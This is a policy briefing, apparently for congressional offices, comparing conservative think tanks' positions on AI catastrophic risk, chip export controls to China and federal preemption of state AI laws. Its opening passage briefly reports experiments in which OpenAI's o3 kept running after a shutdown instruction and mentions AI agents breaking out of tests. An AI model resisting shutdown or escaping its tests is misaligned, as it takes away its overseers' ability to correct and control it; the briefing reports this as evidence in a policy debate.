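AFPI uses the most alarming language of any group here. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow, writes that AI leaders "can't even control the monster they created" (Thayer (2026), in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*). He cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, in which OpenAI's o3 model kept running after an instruction to shut down. He also thinks Amodei is right to worry that AI could become the most serious national security threat in a century.

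Only one of Thayer's 19 headed recommendations addresses mass harm. It asks the government to make sure that safeguards against hacking and biological weapons can withstand jailbreaks, and to prepare to respond to AI-enabled attacks. The rest cover grocery prices, data-center electricity bills, factory jobs, age checks for chatbots and similar matters. Thayer believes no principle is greater than protecting children and the family. He proposes nothing specific against a system that escapes control, so he uses that risk mainly as a reason not to leave AI to the companies. Others at AFPI have looked at the problem more closely, in a research report on the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026.

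Thayer writes that an AI could steal passwords and publish them for hackers to use, and that Mythos "did exactly this to financial institutions." He gives no source, and an office would need evidence before repeating his claim. FAI instead describes Anthropic withholding the model, JPMorgan Chase helping to repair software, and officials meeting bankers to discuss what the model might do. Thayer also praises Trump's executive orders on frontier models and the Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Swanson and Richards criticized that decision in June, saying the department could simply have declined to work with the company.

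American Compass is closest to the populist right, which has added fear of losing control of AI to its older complaints about jobs, children and corporate power. Brad Littlejohn's coalition work puts child safety first. That priority is compatible with any view of runaway AI, because a group that fears extinction may still campaign for chatbot laws if it thinks they are more likely to pass.

Some writers on the populist right are mainly concerned with loss of control. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an essay for The American Conservative magazine, opens with the end of human civilization becoming "a little more thinkable." He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who thought the AI companies cared more about beating one another than about safety, as PBS News' *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers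 of AI development* (2026) reported. Nicastro notes that Amodei then called for an industry-wide slowdown and that nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier AI companies supported the idea. He is scornful of the White House for calling AI risk a hoax and invoking competition with China in reply. The essay gives Nicastro's own view and does not establish that of American Compass, but it shows that a conservative can reach the safety researchers' conclusion from a distrust of powerful companies, without adopting effective altruism.

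### Positions compared

| Organization | Author and date | Mass harm and loss of control | Mythos and the government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage | Swanson and Richards, June 2026 | Reject both "doomers" and accelerationists; want "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" | Mention Mythos in passing; no view on the restriction |
| Heritage | Swanson, July 2026 | Safety advocates exaggerate; a government partnership with large AI firms is the greater threat | Opposed the restriction |
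| R Street | Thierer, June 2023 and June 2026 | Treaties can help with some malicious uses; pauses and a global regulator cannot work | Blamed Anthropic for raising alarm; opposed the restriction |
| Abundance Institute | Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, May 2024 | Talk of AI doom is a "technopanic" | Published before Mythos |
| Abundance Institute | Chilson, in Mowshowitz, June 2026 | Concerned with the terms of government review | Cautiously accepted the June 2 order |
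| AEI | Lyons, May 2026 | Danger from misuse is real, but the government cannot certify safety | Praised Anthropic's restraint; opposed FDA-style approval |
| AEI | Rinehart, July 2026 | Concerned with secret standards and official discretion | Called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" |
| FAI | Hammond, in Mowshowitz, June 2026 | Supports testing, led by a civilian agency | Welcomed the June 2 order |
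| FAI | Ball, May and June 2026 | Immediate security dangers; skeptical of extinction | Opposed the June 2 order and the restriction; wants a law from Congress |
| AFPI | Thayer, August 2026 | Companies cannot control AI; children and families come first | Praised the executive orders |

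## Published positions on competition with China

Nearly all the right-of-center groups that write about AI want the United States to stay ahead of China. RealClearMarkets' *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026) states their shared premise that the country with the strongest commercial technology will have a decisive military and economic advantage. The groups disagree about which policies follow from this. Some want Washington to regulate AI companies less so that they can move faster. Others want to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Still others want to sell American AI to as many countries as possible, so that those countries depend on it instead of Chinese products.

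An office can support all of these positions at once. But they conflict when Congress has to decide whether Nvidia may sell a particular chip in China, because the sale would earn money for an American company and give Chinese AI developers more computing power.

### Regulating less at home

The case for light regulation assumes that the race is close, that domestic rules slow American companies, and that China won't slow down to match. Thierer opposes pauses partly because he doesn't expect China to pause too. Swanson, at Heritage, cites the internet as a precedent in his July column. He writes that the United States invested $3 trillion in it between 1995 and 2025 under light regulation, and that American firms plan to put more than $6 trillion into AI infrastructure in the next five years. He fears that a "safety" mindset would put the planned investment at risk.

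Swanson says China was recently nine months behind the United States and has nearly caught up, but heavy American regulation can't be the main reason, because the United States had no general federal law on AI during that time. Swanson also mentions a shortage of electricity and electricians, which AI safety laws did not cause.

A defender of light regulation could reply that the argument is about the future, since a country with almost no lead can tolerate less delay than one with a nine-month lead. The Commerce Department's order in June kept Anthropic's best public model off the market for 18 days, which is a real setback when rivals release new models every few weeks. But the size of the setback depends on the rule. New York's moratorium on data centers, which Swanson criticizes, could limit computing power for years, while a 30-day government preview delays one product by a month at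 most. Swanson treats them as symptoms of the same attitude, so his column doesn't help an office decide which rules are worth their drawbacks.

Speed also matters less if Chinese companies can copy the results. They do this partly by distillation, the bulk querying of American models that Mahmood described to the China committee, and deregulation would not stop it.

### Denying China chips and the machines that make them

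David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, argued for export controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) grants that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to back strategic technologies. He thinks computing power will probably decide the contest anyway, because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

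Feith's figures suggest that China is far behind the United States in AI chips. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, and the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. China also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, also reports a large American lead, with American companies accounting for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

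These numbers compare chipmakers, but Chinese developers also use American chips, some bought legally, some smuggled, and some rented in foreign data centers. Feith reports an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even so, it means the gap between American and Chinese developers is narrower than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei.

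Much of Feith's testimony is about how chips and computing power get through:

- **Sales policy.** The Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it also approved the more powerful H200. Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, remained off limits.
- **Foreign subsidiaries.** In January 2025 the Biden administration folded its limits on Chinese firms abroad into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May without replacing it. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then apparently buy Blackwell servers, until the Commerce Department said on May 31, 2026 that sellers needed a license.
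- **Remote access.** A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in Southeast Asia or Virginia. The chip never crosses a border, so traditional export controls don't apply.
- **Chipmaking machines.** Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China equipment, parts and servicing. Feith thinks this may be the most important gap of all, since a chip provides compute today but a machine lets China make its own chips for years.

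Critics of the controls say they have already failed. The libertarian magazine Reason pointed out that the ban on selling high-powered chips to China did not stop DeepSeek from developing R1, the model behind its success in early 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) replies that the controls were meant as a "speed bump" to slow China rather than stop it, and that DeepSeek's own founder called them the company's biggest constraint. This is a fair reply, but it makes the policy harder to test, because supporters can say that any Chinese success would have come sooner without the controls. They need an independent measure of the delay. Feith offers one from chipmaking. Since 2019, American and Dutch restrictions on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, have helped keep China from making leading chips in quantity.

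A more serious objection is that controls push China to build its own industry. Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable American controls, so Beijing pursues self-reliance whatever Washington does. His examples show that China doesn't need controls as a motive, but controls could still affect how much it spends or how hard Chinese companies try to replace American suppliers. He argues more convincingly that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia despite any extra motive the controls provide.

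Feith's list of common objections leaves out retaliation, which has already changed American policy once. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. Ten days later, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, Beijing threatened to control any product that contained Chinese rare earths, metals needed for chips and magnets. Markets panicked, and Washington suspended its rule for a year. Feith cites the suspension as an example of weak enforcement. AFPI treats it as a reason to find other suppliers first, through Pax Silica, a State Department program under which more than 20 allies have agreed to build mineral and chip supply chains that do not depend on China. If AFPI is right, the United States can keep stricter controls only as long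 as it can withstand China's response.

### The three chip bills

Feith asked the Senate to pass six bills, each aimed at a different gap. Three became central to the argument in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three by large margins, and negotiators later changed some terms so the bills could go into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the negotiated terms, relying partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

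| Bill | Purpose | House Foreign Affairs vote, 2026 | Terms negotiated for the defense bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Put existing limits on the most advanced chips into law; allow sales of other advanced chips only if they do not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply | 42-2, January 21 | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips; limits on remote access |
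| Chip Security Act | Make it possible to check where exported chips are | 42-0, March 26 | Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones | 36-8, April 22 | 150 days for allies to align; foreign firms need American permission to service restricted machines in China |

The president can currently allow or forbid the sale of a chip to China by changing Commerce Department policy, as the reversals over the H20 showed. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a president who wanted to allow Blackwell sales to China during the bill's ban would first need Congress to change the law.

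The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. A version by Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas would also make exporters report when a chip has left its intended location or someone has tampered with it, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, told congressional leaders in September that the bill would strengthen a belief abroad that American products "cannot be trusted." A foreign buyer might well dislike a chip that reports its location to Washington, but has few alternatives while Nvidia's chips are so far ahead of Huawei's.

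The MATCH Act drew the most opposition in committee and puts the most pressure on allies. The Commerce and State Departments would first ask countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls. If those countries refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines, many of which rely on American technology. Foreign firms would bear most of the cost. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, expects about 20 percent of its revenue to come from China this year.

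### The August letter and the defense bill

On August 27, 2026, Chris Griswold of American Compass, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to make sure that the final defense bill included all three measures. In the letter, which FAI published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), they argued that China should not be able to buy the chips and tools it needs to challenge American dominance. They also argued that legal chip sales to China worsen a shortage that already limits American and allied AI developers.

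The signers quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for denying advanced compute to foreign adversaries. Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) reports that the White House and the technology industry opposed the bills. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, took the same approach as the signers. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says that the bill would "reinforce President Trump's policy." Republicans can cite the president's earlier statements to justify voting against the White House's current position.

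The letter came too late to explain the bills' early success, since House Foreign Affairs had approved all three by April. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on Banks's website, described them as top priorities for lawmakers in both parties who wanted to restrict China's access to chips. It said the bills would go into the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before the full chamber votes. In late August it was still unclear whether House leaders would accept them. A letter from three conservative organizations could have influenced that decision, because it showed Republican leaders that they could support the bills without angering the whole right.

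The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections. Other conservatives argued against the measures. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on the conservative site Townhall two weeks after the vote, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers not to harm the AI chip industry. The precedent was also discouraging, because in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

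On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of Senate Banking, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The same morning, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on export controls. Huang admitted that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The smuggling scandal gave Republicans a reason to act independent of any think tank's letter.

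On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be left out of the defense bill if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was traveling to Washington to lobby against the act. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, so none of the three measures was law.

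R Street, the Abundance Institute, Cato and AEI did not sign the August letter, but that is poor evidence that they oppose the bills. AEI takes no institutional positions, so it could not have signed whatever its scholars think. R Street and the Abundance Institute want light regulation at home, but that position is compatible with supporting or opposing chip controls. A free-market scholar can regard a chip ban as interference with trade or as ordinary national defense. Feith argues for the second view, saying the United States would never have sold rockets to the Soviet Union.

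Matthew Mittelsteadt of Cato criticized the Biden administration's plan to license exports of very large AI models, telling Reason that a lot of training does not by itself make a model intelligent or risky. Thierer, at R Street, attacked the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic in June. Both objected to controls on models, so their comments do not show whether they would support a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. A staffer who needs R Street's or the Abundance Institute's view of these bills would need to ask for it directly.

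### Selling American AI abroad

AFPI's export paper starts from the idea that the country with the largest ecosystem of users and developers will win. Its main example is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. So many researchers and companies have written programs for CUDA that switching to another company's chips would mean redoing a lot of work. AFPI wants foreign countries to become attached to American AI in the same way. It also notes that American companies already hold about half of the world semiconductor market, although the United States accounts for only 19 percent of demand.

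The paper describes an export program that President Trump created in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers data centers, chips, models and applications as a package, and the government helps with financing, diplomacy and export licenses. AFPI thinks the program needs more money and proposes that two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, reserve up to a quarter of their capacity for it, or about $75 billion.

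AFPI opposes selling advanced chips to China, while parts of the chip industry want to sell there too. Outside the right, ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but calls exclusion from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease." Feith replies that market share in China is the wrong measure of success. A Chinese company with Nvidia chips can train better models and build a stronger cloud business, then compete with American companies in other countries.

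Even sales to friendly countries carry a risk of diversion. AFPI notes that most shipments to Malaysia need no export license, although the country is a hub for moving chips on to China. Firms selling to the United Arab Emirates, which has weaker ties to China, have faced much more scrutiny. AFPI would instead base licensing on how much computing power a shipment contains and how likely the chips are to be diverted from their destination. It also suggests the government could require location checks on advanced chips sold through the program. AFPI therefore accepts a version of the tracking that the chip industry is fighting, and its position is closer to the August letter than the paper's title suggests.

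Chinese open models are a harder problem for this strategy, because a country can buy American chips and run a free Chinese model on them. AFPI cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone seller, which built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones in 2025. AFPI calculates that more than 40 percent of African smartphone users now get Chinese AI by default, though they may not use it. Selling complete packages partly addresses the problem because the buyer receives an American model with the chips, but the buyer can later replace that model with a cheaper one.

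The strategy also requires other countries to trust Washington. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent American chip policy as "inconsistent and mercurial" and says that allies need a stable position to plan around. AFPI makes a related complaint about the Diffusion Rule, which placed Portugal in a lower tier than the United Kingdom for no clear reason. The MATCH Act could cause the same resentment on a larger scale, because governments that see Washington dictate what ASML may sell have a reason to avoid depending on American AI.

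### What Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 were taken to prove

In July, Swanson cited two Chinese open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. Conservatives who wanted different policies could all point to these models as support for their positions.

Swanson concluded that the United States cannot risk heavy safety regulation. Four weeks later, the August letter cited reports that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. The signers took the model as evidence that chip controls have gaps and that Congress should tighten them. A critic of the controls could extend Reason's argument about DeepSeek to offer a third explanation, which is that Chinese developers keep producing strong models whatever Washington bans, so the bans do not work.

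Swanson works for the Heritage Foundation, and Chartan signed the letter for its lobbying arm, Heritage Action. Congress could deregulate at home and restrict chips at the same time, but their proposals rest on different accounts of how China caught up. If Moonshot needed smuggled American chips to build Kimi K3, better enforcement might have preserved much of the American lead, and loosening domestic rules is less urgent. If Moonshot could have built the model without those chips, Swanson's warning is stronger and the chip bills will achieve less than their supporters hope.

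The reports about Blackwell chips favor the letter's explanation, at least for Kimi K3, since a company has little reason to break American controls for chips it doesn't need. Kimi K3's strength is also weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the model apparently used some of the best American hardware. But the reports don't give the number of chips Moonshot used or show how much worse the model would have been without them. Distillation may have contributed too, and none of the three bills would stop it. Feith supports a separate bill against distillation, which would identify foreign companies that copy American models and share the information with the models' owners.

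An office can best judge the explanations by their predictions. If leaks were the main cause, Chinese models should fall behind again after a year or two of effective enforcement. If they kept pace while smuggling declined, the skeptics would have a much better case than they had with DeepSeek.

### Using China to argue for safety measures

Republicans most often hear about China as a reason not to regulate AI. Feith comes closest to using it as a reason for regulation. He calls Mythos a warning about how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become and expects similar "moments" in biology. He reasons that if AI can help someone break into a bank or make a biological weapon, the United States should not supply a hostile government with the hardware to build such AI. This argument about catastrophic risk supports government restrictions on what American companies may sell.

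This support for government controls does not extend to domestic AI development, however. Feith says that export controls are consistent with light regulation at home, and none of his recommendations would require an American developer to test a model before release. His domestic proposals concern foreign threats, such as Chinese power equipment that could let an adversary tamper with American data centers. The security rules in AFPI's export paper are likewise meant to keep American technology out of Chinese hands. The August letter mentions cyber-warfare and weapons but does not discuss accidents or loss of control.

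An office worried about those dangers could extend Feith's argument. A secure lead over China would give American developers more time to test their models. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would help inspectors verify an international limit on AI training if governments ever agreed to one. Competition with China is also a reason to protect American models from theft, because a spy who copied Mythos would get its hacking abilities without training a model.

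## Published positions and coalition letters on overriding state AI laws

Right-of-center groups that agree on beating China still disagree about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Republicans tried twice to pass preemption in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and a later attempt to use the defense bill also failed. Reason reported in December that Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy considered preemption federal overreach. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

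Most of the argument on the right is about which state laws Congress should override, for how long, and what federal protections should replace them.

### The case for preemption

The usual complaint is that companies face a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, organized a January 28, 2026, letter to Congress that 42 other organizations signed. Its *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) argues that companies pass the cost of complying with many different rules on to consumers. Thierer, of R Street, told a House Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 that states were importing European-style regulation and that Congress needed to write a national framework promptly.

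In *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, Jared Hayden of the Institute for Family Studies focuses on enacted laws instead of bills. He notes that states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that just 26 of the new laws directly regulate AI companies. Between 2023 and 2025, states enacted 276 laws that address AI in some way, but only 33 of them, from 12 states, set specific rules for companies that develop or deploy it.

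Hayden's count is a good response to David Sacks, who had cited 1,200 state bills as a sign of chaos. It is a weaker response to the companies, because a single law in a large state can change what they do everywhere. Hayden also finds that state laws address common concerns such as transparency and safety. But two laws with the same purpose can still require a company to complete different paperwork for each.

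In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Neil Chilson (2026) of the Abundance Institute bases his case on interstate commerce. He points out that a company trains a model in one state and deploys it in all of them. If California, Colorado and North Carolina each impose different duties on frontier developers, the strictest state could set the rule for the whole country, although nobody outside it voted for its legislators. This is also a reply to conservatives who invoke states' rights, since California's rules would then govern Texans.

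The interstate argument works better for laws about building a model than for laws about using one. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, but it can change what a chatbot tells users in Utah. A Utah law bars mental health chatbots from advertising to users, and other states require "AI companions" to disclose that they are not human. A company could follow such rules state by state, or adopt them everywhere at little cost.

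The signers of the January letter also say that startups, unlike large firms, can't absorb compliance costs. Some opponents of preemption partly agree. Daniel Cochrane, then a Heritage analyst, wrote in June 2025 that California and Colorado were imposing rules that particularly hurt "Little Tech" and developers of open models. States can protect startups without preemption by exempting small companies, but legislatures do not always do so. A startup that sells AI software to hospitals could fall under a state's health care rules regardless of its size.

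The January letter asks only for temporary preemption, which its signers say would give Congress time to write a lasting law while existing laws stay in force. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* adds that early state rules could lock in assumptions that are hard to undo. But Congress might never pass a lasting law, because companies that already have relief from state laws have less reason to support a federal one.

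### The case for leaving states free to act

Conservatives who oppose preemption often call the states "laboratories of democracy," a phrase that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said in June 2025, "Let the states experiment." Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, collected his remark with other conservative objections to the moratorium. In one, the activist Mike Davis warned that AI companies could ignore Florida and Texas laws meant to stop platforms from censoring conservatives.

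An essay in Lawfare disputes the comparison of states to laboratories, because state laws are often permanent and not designed as experiments, with a hypothesis, data, analysis and ideally a repeat trial. That is a fair criticism of how states make policy. But states can still learn something without a controlled trial when another state's law fails or drives companies away, and a ten-year moratorium would have prevented them from learning even in this way.

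Congress's constitutional power to override state AI laws is less contested than the rhetoric suggests. Hayden accepts that Congress may override state law under the Supremacy Clause and calls preemption a normal part of American life. He objects to how broadly technology lobbyists have tried to use it.

A more practical objection is that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them. Supporters of preemption answer that laws against fraud, negligence and other misconduct would still apply to AI. Wesley Hodges, then acting director of Heritage's technology center, criticized this answer in December 2025 in *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* (Hodges, 2025). He compares relying on general laws to Washington abolishing speed limits because the states already have laws against violence and negligence. "If you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts," he writes. He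 argues that general laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and that companies can more easily evade a rule that does not name their technology.

In his best reply, Chilson says that new state laws often hold developers liable for harm that other people cause with their models, which shifts enforcement from the wrongdoer to the company with the most money. This is a reasonable objection when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write scam emails. It is a weak answer to Hodges's main example, a chatbot that encourages a child toward suicide, because the product itself causes the harm, with no third party involved.

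Opponents of preemption also worry about workers. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, defended Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized AI copies of their voices. Supporters could answer that a federal version would also cover singers in states with no such law. They have less to offer on layoffs, since the White House's proposals for workers consist of training, technical assistance and more research.

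### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20 the administration published four pages of recommendations to Congress. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has seven sections, and the last is about preemption. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," and divides state powers roughly as follows:

| States could still | States could not |
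|---|---|
| Enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud | Regulate AI development |
| Decide through zoning where data centers go | Unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be legal without it |
| Set rules for their own use of AI, as in schools and policing | Penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models |

The administration also wants federal rules to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would not create a new AI regulator.

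It is unclear whether a state could keep a law written specifically for chatbots. The White House says Congress should spare "generally applicable" child-protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law about AI companions is not generally applicable, but elsewhere the White House exempts "particular laws to protect children," which might cover it. An office drafting a bill would have to decide whether such a law is exempt, and Hodges's objection depends largely on the answer.

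The framework has more serious consequences for catastrophic risk. States would lose the power to regulate AI development, but Congress would not regulate it in their place. The White House asks only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and that they plan for any concerns, partly by consulting developers. It does not ask for mandatory testing or published safety plans. The framework came out a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos.

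A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required frontier AI companies to publish plans for preventing harm to children and the public. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* reports that the White House told Republican legislators the bill was "unfixable" and contrary to its AI agenda.

Reactions to the framework varied with what each group wanted in return for preemption:

- Chilson compared it to the term sheet that parties exchange early in a business deal. He rejects the charge that it grants AI companies immunity, because they would remain subject to general laws.
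- FAI was also favorable. In Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), it says the moratorium fight had produced a consensus against preemption without a national framework, but had left open what the framework should contain.
- AFPI praised it too.
- Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* calls it a "worthy blueprint" and urges Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to abandon her own, more restrictive AI bill.
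- Hayden prefers Blackburn's bill because it would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers than the federal ones.

Blackburn's approach is called a federal floor because states may add to it. Chilson wants something closer to a ceiling. Both are forms of preemption, so an office that hears a group "supports preemption" should ask which one it means.

### Did Heritage change its position?

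Heritage analysts were among the best-known conservative opponents of the 2025 moratorium. In a June 6 article, Cochrane criticized the House version for blocking state laws "with no federal safeguards to replace them." He also feared that its broad definition of automated systems would cover state laws requiring parental consent or age checks on social media.

The Senate version instead offered states $500 million for AI projects on condition that they stop enforcing their AI laws. Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025), in *Senate’s Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed*, argued that this version also put at risk much of the $42.45 billion already promised to states under BEAD, a federal broadband program. Supporters said the conditions would bind only states that chose to take the new money. Cochrane and Fitzhenry replied that the Commerce Department could take back earlier grants and attach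 the conditions when it reissued them.

They thought the plan would also fail to restrain the states it was aimed at. California's broadband award was $1.9 billion, against an annual state budget of about $327 billion, and New York's was even smaller relative to its budget. Both states could refuse the money and keep regulating. Poorer conservative states with large rural populations would be more likely to give in, which would leave California and New York to write rules for the country.

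This argument applied only to a moratorium tied to funding, because California couldn't escape a direct federal ban by turning down a grant. Cochrane and Fitzhenry's other argument, that states should be free to act while Congress has no plan of its own, applies to both a funding-based moratorium and a direct ban.

Even in 2025, Heritage's analysts did not defend every state law. Cochrane was willing to accept narrow federal limits on bills modeled on those of California and Colorado. In August, *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane 2025) proposed letting AI companies choose a federal or state "charter," much as a business can incorporate in Delaware and operate elsewhere. A company that met the charter's standards on matters such as child safety and transparency would get some protection from lawsuits. Minimum federal standards would discourage states from competing to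 offer the weakest charter. The plan is friendlier to states than a moratorium, but if xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose conflicting rules on the subjects the charter covered.

Hodges wrote in December that the country needs national AI standards and that concerns about a patchwork of state laws are legitimate. But he opposed freezing state laws before federal standards existed.

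Swanson and Richards take a different tone in their June 2026 Backgrounder, attributing the hundreds of new state proposals to "panicked overreactions." They are thankful that the federal system distributes power, but warn that "conflicting and ill-considered state laws" would end America's competitive edge. They do not recommend a preemption bill, withdraw the 2025 objections, or say what federal protection would have to be in place before preemption. They are as concerned about children as Cochrane is, but look more to parents and age-appropriate limits than to state legislatures.

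In March 2026 Heritage made Dean Ball a visiting fellow, according to The Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Foundation Welcomes New Visiting Fellow for Technology and the Human Person* (2026). Swanson replaced Hodges as head of the technology center on June 1, three weeks before the Backgrounder came out. The Heritage Foundation's *Director, Center for Technology and the Human Person*, the job notice for the post, describes the director as Heritage's primary technology expert, who reports to the vice president for social and domestic policy. Richards holds that title, so the paper came from the two people best placed to set Heritage's position on AI.

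Heritage changed its staff and emphasis, but these texts do not show that it reversed its position. Its analysts opposed the 2025 moratorium and accepted limited federal action. Its new director criticizes state laws without endorsing a federal ban on them. An office could quote Heritage against the 2025 moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* did so, crediting a passage from Cochrane's article to the "Heritage Foundation." The office would need a clearer statement than the Backgrounder to claim that Heritage now supports preemption.

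### Who signed the letters

The 43 signers of the January letter fall into several groups:

- National free-market and conservative organizations: Americans for Prosperity, the Abundance Institute, R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Americans for Tax Reform, American Consumer Institute, Center for a Free Economy, Center for American Principles, Citizen Outreach, Committee for Justice, Consumer Choice Center, Council for Citizens Against Government Waste, Digital Liberty, Frontiers of Freedom, Independent Women, Market Institute, National Legal and Policy Center, Parkview Institute, Taxpayers Protection Alliance and Young Voices.
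- State think tanks: Bluegrass Institute, Freedom Foundation of Minnesota, Goldwater Institute, James Madison Institute, John Locke Foundation, Mackinac Center, Mountain States Policy Center, New Hampshire Pine Tree Public Policy, Pelican Institute, Rhode Island Center for Freedom & Prosperity and Rio Grande Foundation.
- Industry groups: Build American AI, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Insights Association and NetChoice.
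- Groups that speak for particular constituencies: 60 Plus Association, American Association of Senior Citizens, Concerned Veterans for America, the LIBRE Initiative and Stop Child Predators.
- Two others: Alliance for the Future and Ginn Economic Consulting.

The 11 state think tanks show that working on state policy doesn't commit a conservative group to defending state AI laws.

Independent Women (2026) published a second letter on March 24, urging Congress to adopt the White House framework. It has 32 signatures, including two from people at Advancing American Freedom. Twenty-eight of the January signers signed again, but R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute did not.

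| Organization | January letter | March letter | Other evidence of its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | Signed | Signed | Chilson defends the framework |
| R Street | Signed | Did not sign | Thierer wants a national framework |
| Heritage | Did not sign | Did not sign | Opposed the 2025 moratorium; Swanson and Richards warn of a patchwork |
| FAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Wants a national framework with any preemption |
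| AFPI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Praised the March framework |
| American Compass | Did not sign | Did not sign | Littlejohn wants federal protections first |
| Institute for Family Studies | Did not sign | Did not sign | Hayden accepts narrow preemption |
| AEI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Takes no institutional positions |
| Cato and Hudson | Did not sign | Did not sign | No position established here |

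Thierer signed the letter on behalf of R Street and Chilson on behalf of the Abundance Institute, so both groups were on record in January as favoring temporary preemption of "certain" state laws. The letter does not specify which laws or how long preemption would last, so a signer might accept three years but reject ten.

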